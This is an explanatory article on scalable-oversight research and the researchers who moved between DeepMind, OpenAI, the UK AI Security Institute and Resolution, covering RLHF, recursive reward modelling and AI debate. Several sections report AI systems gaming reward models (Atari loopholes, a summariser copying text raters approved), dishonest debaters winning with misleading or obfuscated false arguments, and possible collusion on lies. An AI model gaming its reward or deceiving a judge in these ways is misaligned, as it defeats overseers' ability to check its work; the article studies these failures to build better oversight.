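# How oversight researchers moved between DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, and what moved with them

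## The people, the three organisations and the problem they worked on

Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two of its main proposals come from researchers who have changed employers several times. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Geoffrey Irving, with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed debate at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Leike went to OpenAI in early 2021. Irving went to DeepMind, then to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and in 2026 to Resolution, a new nonprofit. Several colleagues made similar moves. The job changes are fairly easy to establish, but how far the research moved with the people is much harder to tell.

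### A summary that nobody has time to check

Suppose an editor asks an assistant for a one-page summary of a 600-page book and has ten minutes to judge the result. The editor can see whether the page is coherent and reads well, but only someone who had read the book could tell whether the summary omits the most important chapter or gets the argument backwards. If the assistant's pay depends on the editor's verdict, the assistant gains by writing pages that look right, whether or not they are. A reviewer has the same problem with a long computer program, which may pass the few tests there is time to run and still fail on other inputs.

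AI developers are in the editor's position because of how they train language models. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose steps Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, laid out in a talk. People answer questions about what is good, usually by looking at two outputs and picking the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. It gives every output a score, *r*, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. Developers usually take the chance that a person prefers output A to output B to be

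e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

so that equal scores mean even odds and a lead of one point means about a 73% chance. In the last step they train the original system by trial and error, pushing it towards whatever earns a high score. The reward model stands in for the people at this stage, since nobody could rate every attempt by hand.

The system therefore learns to produce what the reward model scores highly, which depends on what the raters chose. OpenAI researchers saw the consequence in an early experiment, whose abstract Irving reproduces among his *Selected papers*. They used 60,000 human labels to train a model to summarise text, compared with 5,000 for simpler tasks in which the model continued a text in a given style. For the summaries, they had asked the raters only to check accuracy. The raters preferred sentences copied from the source, so the model learned to copy. The researchers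 could notice this fault because it is easy to compare a summary with a short text. Such a fault could go unseen in a summary of the 600-page book, or in the work of a model that knows more than its raters.

Irving's 2019 slides include a sketch of this worry, drawn without data, that plots the reward a human would predict and the actual reward against the strength of the AI system. The two diverge once the system passes human level. In a 2026 interview with Tom Reed, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Irving offered an analogy from the board game Go. A Go program that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that beat this opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, once a decent amateur player, found that too many games against weak players made his own play worse. Leike reached the same view of RLHF, telling Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*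 that it "fundamentally assumes that humans really understand what the system is doing in detail".

In that interview Leike defined scalable oversight as a portfolio of techniques for using AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. The two proposals that matter most here are recursive reward modelling and debate. In recursive reward modelling, developers use reward models to train AI assistants on tasks that people can judge, and the assistants then help people judge a harder task. Those judgements are used to train the next assistants, and the cycle repeats. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one.

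In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), Irving explained why anyone would need such schemes. A model might base one answer on 100 terabytes of text, so its full reasons would be far too long for anyone to read. The task is to find a form of exchange that shows a person the small part on which the answer depends. Irving separated this from the problem of getting a model to make an honest attempt at explaining itself. He said he worked mostly on the first problem and assumed rough success on the second. This is a large assumption, and many safety researchers work only on that problem. Filan also raised the concern that methods for getting strong behaviour out of weak human signals make AI systems more capable as well as safer. Irving agreed that the risk was real, but said that people need to keep pace with what the models are doing and that he saw no way to do so without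 such methods.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and the institute

DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for $400 million, according to *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023). Google funds the laboratory, which ran largely on its own until 2023, when Google merged it with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. Irving had worked at Google Brain before joining OpenAI. OpenAI, in San Francisco, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and now depends on sales of its models and on outside investors, notably Microsoft. Both organisations build frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, so their safety staff can work on a model before its public release.

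The UK AI Security Institute is the youngest of the three. The British government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute reports a budget of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, Hürriyet Daily News).

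The institute tests other developers' frontier models, often before release, but trains none itself. It needs the developers' consent to run these tests. In 2024 the companies' commitments to give it early access were voluntary and non-binding, according to TIME's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024). Two years later it still had no legal power to compel anyone, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Foreign governments can also restrict its access. The White House for a time blocked British officials from testing advanced American models, then reversed the decision, according to press reports relayed by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

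Access to models affects which research each organisation can do. In his 2026 essay *Reflections on AISI* (AISI is the institute), Irving wrote that the work that goes most smoothly inside an AI company is experiments that need full-scale training or complete access to the internals of the strongest models. He had once thought this was most of the safety work worth doing, but came to think he had been wrong. Debate is a partial test of his later view, because some of the research is mathematics that needs no frontier model, while training frontier models to debate requires access to them.

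Irving next went to Resolution, which also has no models of its own. Resolution announced that its only funder, the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, had granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution's founders expect that they may need to invest heavily in security before any company will share its strongest models with them.

### Who moved, and when

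Sources often confuse the dates of Irving's move into government. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that he left DeepMind to join the institute in December 2023 and officially started in April 2024, after some months of family travel and mathematics. His *Why I joined AISI* also gives April 2024 for the start. The institute announced his appointment in February 2024, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* described him as "currently" a safety researcher at DeepMind. The gap matters for assigning credit because the institute already had 24 researchers when it announced his appointment, and most of its technical work when he arrived consisted of evaluations, which test what models can do and how well their safeguards hold.

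Irving's earlier move from OpenAI to DeepMind is harder to date. He was still giving talks for OpenAI on 24 April 2019. UKTN credits him with two years there, and he and his co-authors had published the debate proposal in 2018, so he probably left in 2019 or 2020. Leike's dates are firmer. Filan introduced him as having spent four years at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in early 2021. Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever did (Fortune, 2024). The two had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Leike now co-leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, a rival AI company, according to *Jan Leike*, a biography from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

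Four DeepMind researchers who had worked on language models also went to OpenAI. Only Jacob Menick's move is dated to the month, in a third-party career profile, The Org's *Jacob Menick*. Maja Trebacz was a research engineer at DeepMind before joining OpenAI. MATS lists scalable oversight among her work at OpenAI but gives no dates. Nat McAleese and Amelia (Mia) Glaese co-wrote a 2022 paper on finding agreement between people with different preferences, according to ML Anthology's *McAleese, Nat*. Trebacz and McAleese both co-wrote OpenAI's 2024 paper on critique models, which point out flaws in another model's output, so they must have moved before it was published.

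In 2026 Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, all on the institute's staff, helped to found Resolution. Clark (2026) reported the launch on 15 June in *Import AI 461*, using the organisation's first name, Sequent. The founders dropped that name two weeks later because another start-up already had it. Resolution's launch announcement still listed Irving as the institute's Chief Scientist, so the launch date was not his last day there.

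| Date | Who | From | To | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 or 2020 | Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI | DeepMind | Inferred from Irving's slides and UKTN |
| Early 2021 | Jan Leike | DeepMind | OpenAI | Filan |
| Left May 2022, started September 2022 | Jacob Menick | DeepMind | OpenAI | The Org |
| Between 2022 and 2024 | Maja Trebacz, Nat McAleese | DeepMind | OpenAI | Inferred from their papers |
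| 2022 or later | Amelia (Mia) Glaese | DeepMind | OpenAI | Inferred from her papers |
| Accepted December 2023, started April 2024 | Geoffrey Irving | DeepMind | The institute | *Reflections on AISI* |
| Resigned May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Anthropic | Fortune |
| Mid-2026 | Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau | The institute | Resolution | Resolution and Clark |

Staff have also left the institute for the companies. Tomek Korbak worked there on safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and now monitors AI agents for OpenAI, according to MATS's *Tomek Korbak*. MATS also reports that Ollie Matthews moved from the institute's AI control team, which studies how to contain models that may be working against their users, to OpenAI's alignment team. Neither biography is dated.

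### Four kinds of evidence that an agenda moved

A new employer may take up a line of research because a recruit brought it, or because the whole field was taking it up. Irving told Reed that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all now plan to use some version of scalable oversight, though Irving never worked at Anthropic. So a topic appearing after a person's arrival is weak evidence that the person brought it. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish the two cases.

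Papers are the easiest evidence to check because they name their authors and usually their employers. But a paper can come out after an author has changed jobs. DeepMind's paper on improving language models by retrieving text appeared at a conference in July 2022 with Menick among its 28 authors, two months after Menick had left. Long author lists also don't show who set the direction. Irving advised most of the institute's research teams, so his name can appear on work that has little to do with debate. His entry in a publication database, *Geoffrey Irving*, includes an August 2025 paper on filtering training data, alongside two papers on debate from that May and June.

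Team mandates and hiring notices come closer to showing what a group meant to do. In one notice, DeepMind gave its Scalable Alignment Team the job of keeping highly capable AI systems in line with people's wishes, even when people struggle to work out what they wish for. These texts are advertisements, though, and they describe intentions. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 with a four-year goal, and both leaders had left within a year. Web pages also go out of date. A June 2026 copy of the institute's staff page still lists Irving as Chief Scientist. Employers also rename the same work. Irving led a Reflection team at OpenAI and a Scalable Alignment team at DeepMind, and DeepMind has since started calling this kind of research amplified oversight.

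The old group's later publications are probably the best evidence, since they come closest to a comparison of the group with and without the person who left. If the work stops when someone leaves, it probably depended on them. But papers already under way keep coming out for a year or so, and successors may continue the work. Irving tells safety researchers thinking of leaving a company that it would probably "pick up the slack" to some degree. A gap in publications is also hard to interpret. In 2022 Irving told Filan that his group at DeepMind had done "bits and pieces" of long, multi-round debate but nothing in a form it had shared, so anyone judging by publications alone would have concluded that the work had lapsed.

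A researcher's own account is often the only source for motives and the best one for dates. It is weaker on consequences, because people revise their views. Irving left DeepMind believing he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy, and wrote two years later: "This was a bad take!" Both of his essays on the institute also end by asking readers to apply for jobs there. Such accounts need the most care when they assign credit. Leike's biography says he "prototyped" RLHF at DeepMind, while Resolution's launch announcement, which was also a pitch to recruits and funders, says Irving played an important early role in establishing it at OpenAI and DeepMind. Both statements may well be true, but the 2017 paper that introduced the method for deep learning had six authors, who included Leike, Christiano and Amodei but not Irving.

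## Reward modelling at DeepMind and debate at OpenAI, 2017 to 2019

Recursive reward modelling and debate both started from a training method that OpenAI and DeepMind staff developed together. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. They thanked both companies for encouraging the collaboration.

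### Learning from comparisons

The researchers wanted to train agents on tasks that have no score. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well, and hard for a person to demonstrate a backflip on a one-legged robot, though anyone can tell a backflip from a fall. Their system ran the steps of RLHF in parallel, so the reward model and the agent kept learning together. Software picked pairs of clips from the agent's play, each one to two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards for each moment in it, and the preference formula from the previous section turned the two scores into the probability that a person would prefer one clip to the other. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random, because people make mistakes even when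 one clip is obviously better.

With 700 comparisons per task, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks performed almost as well as agents trained on the true score. Results on seven Atari video games were more uneven, even with 5,500 comparisons. The one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour. The authors estimated that labour for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing cost about $25.

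The most important failure for oversight occurred when the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model was trained only on early, clumsy play and captured only part of the real goal. In Pong, one agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless identical rallies.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) looked at this failure more closely. Four of its six authors, including Leike, worked at DeepMind, and the other two, Irving and Amodei, worked at OpenAI. Leike and Irving had therefore written about reward models together some two years before Leike joined OpenAI. The team first trained the agent to imitate recordings of an expert player and then improved it with comparisons. The combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games and exceeded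 human performance in two, Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

The researchers then froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three games the agent found loopholes that raised its predicted reward while its actual score collapsed. When labelling continued during training, the exploits appeared in the clips and were marked down, and the researchers found no lasting exploitation. However, most of these labels came from a program that used the game's real score. Human raters did worse in several games. They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising, which taught some agents to repeat useless movements.

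Continued labelling corrects an exploit only if the rater recognises it. Raters usually can when they are judging a 1.7-second clip from a video game. Recursive reward modelling and debate are both meant for tasks where a rater could see the exploit and still approve it.

### Recursive reward modelling

At DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the method into a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They asked how to create agents that act according to a user's intentions. They kept the basic loop from 2017, in which the reward model learns what to achieve and the agent learns how to achieve it. In principle, this one method could deal with many safety problems, because a good enough reward model will give a low score to any kind of bad behaviour that people can recognise.

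The paper's argument assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Peer reviewers, for example, routinely assess papers they could not have written. Similarly, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take an exponentially long time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. The paper notes that the second assumption fails when the answer is a bare "yes" or "no", because judging the answer is then as hard as answering the question. It argues that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to find. This solution is less reliable if a system has learned to give convincing explanations for wrong answers.

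Leike and colleagues proposed applying reward modelling recursively for outcomes that a person cannot evaluate alone. The first agent, A₁, trains on unaided human feedback. At each later step *k*, the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁, helps the user evaluate Aₖ's work. It might summarise long material, fetch relevant facts or solve a smaller problem that the user has split off. The helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task Aₖ is learning.

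One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. It can be extended to three levels, with invented numbers:

- **A₁ finds passages.** It receives one sentence about a plot and one 20-page chapter, and returns the passages that support or contradict the sentence. A person can read 20 pages and see whether A₁ missed anything, so the basic loop is enough.
- **A₂ summarises novels.** It reads 600 pages and writes 40 sentences on the plot and characters. To rate a summary, the person has A₁ find the passages that bear on each sentence, and reads perhaps 60 pages of extracts.
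- **A₃ writes novels.** The person compares two novels through A₂'s summaries, together with reports from other assistants on spelling or pacing, and reads a chapter here and there.

The example also has the weaknesses that worried Leike and colleagues. A plot summary contains no information about the prose, so if no assistant reports on prose, A₃ can write badly without losing reward. People must therefore split an evaluation into parts that cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues suggested training one agent to propose a split and another to point out what it omits. Errors may also build up. If A₁ overlooks contradictions that depend on irony, A₂ earns full reward for misreading ironic scenes, and A₃ then earns reward for novels whose summaries are better than the books. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors grow from level to level or whether training can damp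 them. They argued that if the errors stay bounded, one can reason as in a proof by induction, with each trustworthy agent supporting the next.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" reported no experiments with recursive reward modelling and warned readers that the proposal was not a finished plan. It also set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

### The debate game

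OpenAI's proposal had come out six months earlier. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents receive a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner, and might be told to choose the agent that made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, and a single network can play both sides and improve by competing with itself, as the strongest Go programs did. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

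Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which swings the judge to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice cannot change the judge's mind again, so she resigns and Bali wins. The debate goes on until an agent gives up because the judge can feel sure while missing something, as happened twice here.

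A complete case for Bali would cover beaches, prices, jet lag, the weather in February, and every reply to every point. These possibilities form a tree far too large for a person to read. The judge sees only one path through it, but when both players are strong, that path is good evidence about the rest. Alice chose the passport objection because it was her best chance, so if it fails, her other arguments would probably have failed too. Similarly, an amateur who cannot assess a professional's moves in Go can still watch one game, count the score and learn something about which player is better.

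The rules follow from this reasoning. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, even if Hawaii were the best choice, because she would have conceded that Alaska was wrong. The reasoning also assumes that debaters can find the best line of argument, but later experiments at OpenAI revealed obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither side could locate.

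Irving and colleagues made the power of the game precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question *q*. If H answers questions by itself, it can handle the class of problems called P. If a powerful agent proposes a solution *x* and H only checks it, the reach extends to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check, however hard they are to find. Irving and colleagues placed learning from human preferences at this level, since a person who cannot do the backflip can still recognise one. Now add an opponent who may raise any objection *y*. The question becomes whether some solution survives every objection:

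∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

where ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". Further turns add further quantifiers. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a fast judge with whom best play in such a debate gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines, because textbooks already show that every PSPACE problem has the form of an alternating formula like the one above. One debater chooses the values that follow each ∃ and the other chooses those that follow each ∀. The first can force a win exactly when the formula is true.

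Irving and colleagues illustrated this by counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below 1,000. The right answer is 168, but Alice claims 170. She must also state how many lie below 500, and correctly says 95. This commits her to 75 primes between 500 and 1,000, where there are really 73, so Bob challenges that half. Alice has to divide her 75 between two smaller ranges, Bob picks one in which she is wrong, and so on. After about ten halvings they are arguing over a single number. The judge does only simple arithmetic up to that point, then tests whether the number is prime. If Alice had begun with 168, she could have given true figures throughout, and Bob would have had nothing to attack. For the primes below 10¹⁰⁰ the game needs only about 330 halvings, although nobody could check the candidates one by one.

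But an honest Alice has to know the correct counts, and the theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power to work them out. It also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes. At DeepMind, Irving returned to the question of how much computation an honest debater needs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) noted that the 2018 framework assumed an honest side able to simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps, and introduced protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. These protocols also covered systems that behave partly at random. The original method failed for such systems, as the 2018 paper acknowledged, because a liar could choose chance events that are each plausible but extremely improbable together.

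### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The 2018 paper contained one experiment with machines, which used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to name a digit from six lit pixels picked at random, and a second judge worked from four. Two debaters saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated higher. A debater could not lie about a pixel but could choose a misleading one.

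A search program, not a trained model, played both debaters, trying 10,000 continuations before each move with full access to the judge's network. The researchers played every image against all nine possible lies and counted it as a loss for honesty if any lie succeeded. They also ran a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar uncommitted | Honest side wins, liar committed |
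|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With six pixels, about half of the improvement comes from letting the debaters choose the evidence and about half from making the liar commit to one answer. With four pixels, most of the improvement comes from the commitment. The lies that still succeeded were mostly 4s passed off as 9s and 5s passed off as 8s. Debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest debater could not show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

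This is modest support for the central claim. The game had no language and no human judge, and neither side could fake evidence, so it tested whether an honest selection of true facts beats a misleading one. The team also built a website for a human version, in which two people argue in words about a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice, the honest player, points to the cat's green eye, Bob may have to call it a blade of grass, and she can reply that the grass would then continue above and below, narrowing the argument until a single pixel settles it. Irving and colleagues reported that the honest player usually won, but they had only played the game informally.

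### What each group made of the other's method

The two groups read each other's drafts. Irving and colleagues thanked Leike for comments on early versions of debate, and Leike and colleagues thanked Irving for detailed feedback. Both proposals draw on iterated amplification, a scheme Christiano was developing at OpenAI. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, the person combines the answers, and the model trains on the result. Irving and colleagues wrote that they had found debate while trying to understand amplification better. Leike and colleagues called recursive reward modelling an instance of amplification that uses reward models instead of imitation.

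"AI Safety via Debate" came first, so it could discuss only ordinary learning from preferences, which it placed one step up its ladder of complexity classes, at NP. It also proposed using this kind of learning, because people cannot judge millions of debates. A reward model would learn to predict the human judge's verdicts and stand in for the judge most of the time, so a laboratory that trains models by debate still needs reward modelling.

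Leike and colleagues considered their own approach the most promising and listed debate among the alternatives. They called debate's MNIST results promising, but wanted evidence on whether truth has the advantage when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge well when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. They also adopted the complexity analogy, which they credited to Irving. In their version, each extra level of assistance adds a quantifier, as each extra turn does in a debate.

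The two methods differ mainly in how the helper earns its reward. In recursive reward modelling, a person rates how useful the assistance was, and so must be able to recognise good assistance. In debate, a helper earns reward by beating an opponent, which has an incentive to expose bad help. Irving and colleagues saw an advantage for debate when no person could think of the right question to ask, because a trained opponent might. The drawback is that debate trains systems to be convincing, which they conceded "sounds dangerous". They considered rewarding both agents for honesty, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to score by, so the agents could collude on consistent lies.

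Irving and Amodei also disagreed within OpenAI about whether good behaviour generalises. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that they had argued about it at a blackboard in 2018 or 2019. As he remembers it, Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would go on behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected an abrupt change somewhere between human-level and superhuman ability, with all the training data coming from below that point. Careful supervision of weaker models might be most of what developers need if Amodei was right, but if Irving was right, they need a form of supervision that still works beyond that point, which was the purpose of debate.

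This is one man's recollection, some seven years later, and he now leads research at an organisation founded on the same doubt. Amodei also co-wrote the debate proposal, so he evidently thought the method worth developing. Debate does not remove the need for good generalisation either. The three authors wrote that it was not designed to keep a system reliable in unfamiliar conditions and that they expected to need other methods for that.

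### Language models and human judges, 2019

In 2018 debate had no models that could argue in words, and no evidence that people could judge the arguments. Irving's group worked on both problems in 2019.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2017 method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. Its eight authors included Christiano, Amodei and, listed last, Irving. One reason they gave for working on language was oversight, since an agent may have to explain itself to a person before the person can supervise it well. Here they cited debate, amplification and Leike's reward modelling together.

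Raters picked the best of four possible continuations of a text. Training then maximised an adjusted version of the reward model's score, *r*:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the continuation, ρ the original model's probability of writing *y*, and π the probability under the model in training. The second term penalises drift from the original model, and β sets how strongly. Without this penalty, training could push the model towards incoherent text that scores well.

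The method needed relatively few comparisons to learn style. After the new model was trained on 5,000, raters preferred its cheerful or vividly descriptive continuations to the original model's in 86% to 88% of cases. When summarising, the model learned to copy, as the previous section described. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

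Accuracy is the one merit of copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model made only supported statements in 26 and 29, against 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. Accuracy cannot explain why raters also preferred copied text to good human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences because this was a quick check, and admitted that they had not noticed this in time. When the researchers and the hired raters chose among the same four summaries of a Reddit post, they agreed only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time.

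The Atari experiments had suggested that continued labelling would catch exploits. Ziegler and colleagues kept labelling throughout training, but this didn't catch the copying because the raters approved of it. New labels can only correct behaviour that raters recognise as wrong, so the quality of human judges became a research question of its own.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell, a colleague at OpenAI, argued that researchers could test debate before machines were able to do it, by having people play the debaters. Two people would debate in front of a third, who would act as judge, to see whether honesty is the winning strategy. Honest players winning most of the time would not be enough to show this, because their opponents might be unpractised liars. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would correct judges' biases and extend what they can work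 out if the judges were above some threshold of ability, and would make the biases worse if they were below it. They called this an intuition and did not know on which side of the threshold most people fall.

They set demanding criteria for a good test task. The experimenters must know the right answer while the judge does not, and the false answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, and their tone or hesitation must not reveal who is lying. The full argument must be too long to write out but contain some facts that the judge can check. The cat-and-dog game met most of these conditions, but a judge could ruin it by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. An honest player does this easily, but a human liar stalls, although a machine liar might not.

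They also tried a few debates between experts, on questions from theoretical computer science. In one, about whether two complexity classes are probably equal, the layperson who watched the whole debate chose the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't correct the mistake because they never noticed it. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout, then showed the transcript to new judges. *AI safety needs social scientists*, the post announcing the paper on OpenAI's website, reported that the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. Irving also hired Beth Barnes, who went on to run human debates at OpenAI.

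## Geoffrey Irving's move to DeepMind

Geoffrey Irving was working on human debates at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, as one of the four main researchers on its "Reflection-Humans" team, according to *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues. By January 2021 he was supervising an intern, Adam Gleave, at DeepMind, according to Gleave's CV. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he joined OpenAI in the summer of 2017, and UKTN reports that he spent two years there, which would point to a departure in the second half of 2019, most likely near its end. His entry in a publication database has no papers for 2020.

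Irving has given no public reason for leaving OpenAI, although he has explained both of his later moves. A non-disparagement agreement is unlikely to be the reason for his silence. OpenAI had many departing employees sign one but reportedly never offered one to him, and he publicly criticised the company during its boardroom crisis of November 2023. There is also no public evidence linking his departure to the state of the debate research, which his colleagues continued.

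### Physics problems for a judge who had not seen them

Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired to run the human experiments, had already moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. Filan's podcast AXRP (2021) introduced her as an OpenAI researcher who had previously been research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist.

Her team wanted rules that would let an evaluator get correct answers from experts without being an expert. They tested the rules on physics problems with definite answers. One person argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, in front of a judge who had not seen the problem. When the dishonest debater won, the researchers worked out how, changed the rules to block the trick and played again. Irving remembers it as a quick cycle of finding and fixing flaws.

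Many of the tricks depended on the imprecision of ordinary language. Debaters could argue at length over definitions when a statement's truth depended on them, so the researchers told judges to decide which answer was better instead of which was true. Debaters could also mislead the judge with accurate statements, so the team let the other side argue instead about which answer was better, given everything said in that round.

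Another trick was to use one word in two senses. Suppose the question is whether a bathroom scale reads higher than usual in a lift accelerating upwards, which it does. Bob, who has to argue that it doesn't, says that a scale shows a person's weight and that riding in a lift does not change a person's weight. "Weight" means the reading on the scale in the first claim and the pull of gravity in the second. If Alice attacks either claim, Bob switches to the meaning that makes it true.

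The researchers addressed this with cross-examination. Alice may ask a copy of Bob from earlier in the debate, before he could see where the argument was heading, what he means by "weight". Whichever meaning he gives, half of his sentence is false. The judge can also see whether the copy and the later Bob disagree. This rule should work better for AI systems than for the people who tested it, because developers can copy a machine debater exactly.

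In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* that they had found a problem no rule would fix. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. In BlueDot's *Debate Update*, an audio version of the post made for AI safety courses, they say this might be "an important quantitative limitation" on both debate and amplification. By "quantitative" they meant that these methods may still extend what people can judge, though perhaps not nearly as far as the theory had promised.

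### A false argument that neither side can fault

The 2018 prime-counting game worked because the honest player knew the correct count for every range and could always attack the half that contained the lie. With a small change to the game, the honest player no longer knows these counts.

Suppose the question is whether 10,403 is a prime number. It is not, because 101 × 103 = 10,403, but imagine that neither debater can find those factors, just as nobody can factor a well-chosen 600-digit number. Alice, who is honest, still knows from a quick test that 10,403 is not prime. If N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For 10,403 the remainder is 9,296, which proves that it is not prime without revealing its factors.

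Bob claims that 10,403 is prime. If it were not, it would have a divisor between 2 and its square root, which is just under 102. So Bob claims that no number from 2 to 101 divides it, and he splits this into two smaller claims, one covering 2 to 51 and the other 52 to 101. One of these is false, but Alice doesn't know which and has to guess. If she challenges the range from 2 to 51, she is attacking a true claim, and the judge will find for Bob. If she guesses correctly, Bob halves the range again and she has to guess again. Reaching 101 takes about seven rounds, and her chance of getting there is roughly 1 in 100. For a 600-digit number with two 300-digit factors, there are about 1,000 rounds and her chance is around 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

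Cross-examining Bob does not help, because he doesn't know where the error is either, so his answers can't reveal it. Alice can say that there must be a flaw somewhere, but in the debates Irving described to 80,000 Hours, the liar replied that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it. The judge cannot simply believe Alice, because then a dishonest debater could defeat any long, true argument by making the same claim.

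The example makes Alice's task look easier in one respect, because she could present the remainder test itself and a judge who can do arithmetic could check it. The difficulty is greatest when the honest debater's knowledge has no short form that a judge could check, as with a physicist's sense that an answer is the wrong size, or whatever a neural network has learned from billions of pages. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, described this as a gap between two versions of the same computation. The version that an AI system can judge may be short, while the version made of steps that a person can judge may be too long for any system to write out. Debaters then have to use the short version to explore one path through the long one, and according to the post, natural rules for doing so lead back to obfuscated arguments.

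Irving counts this as a case where experiments with people corrected the theory. The 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the factor at once. He now believes the same problem threatens every method of scalable oversight, including amplification, once models work on things people cannot reliably judge. Even a superintelligent model, in his words, is "not infinitely strong". It might be good at producing evidence for a false claim but bad at finding the evidence against it.

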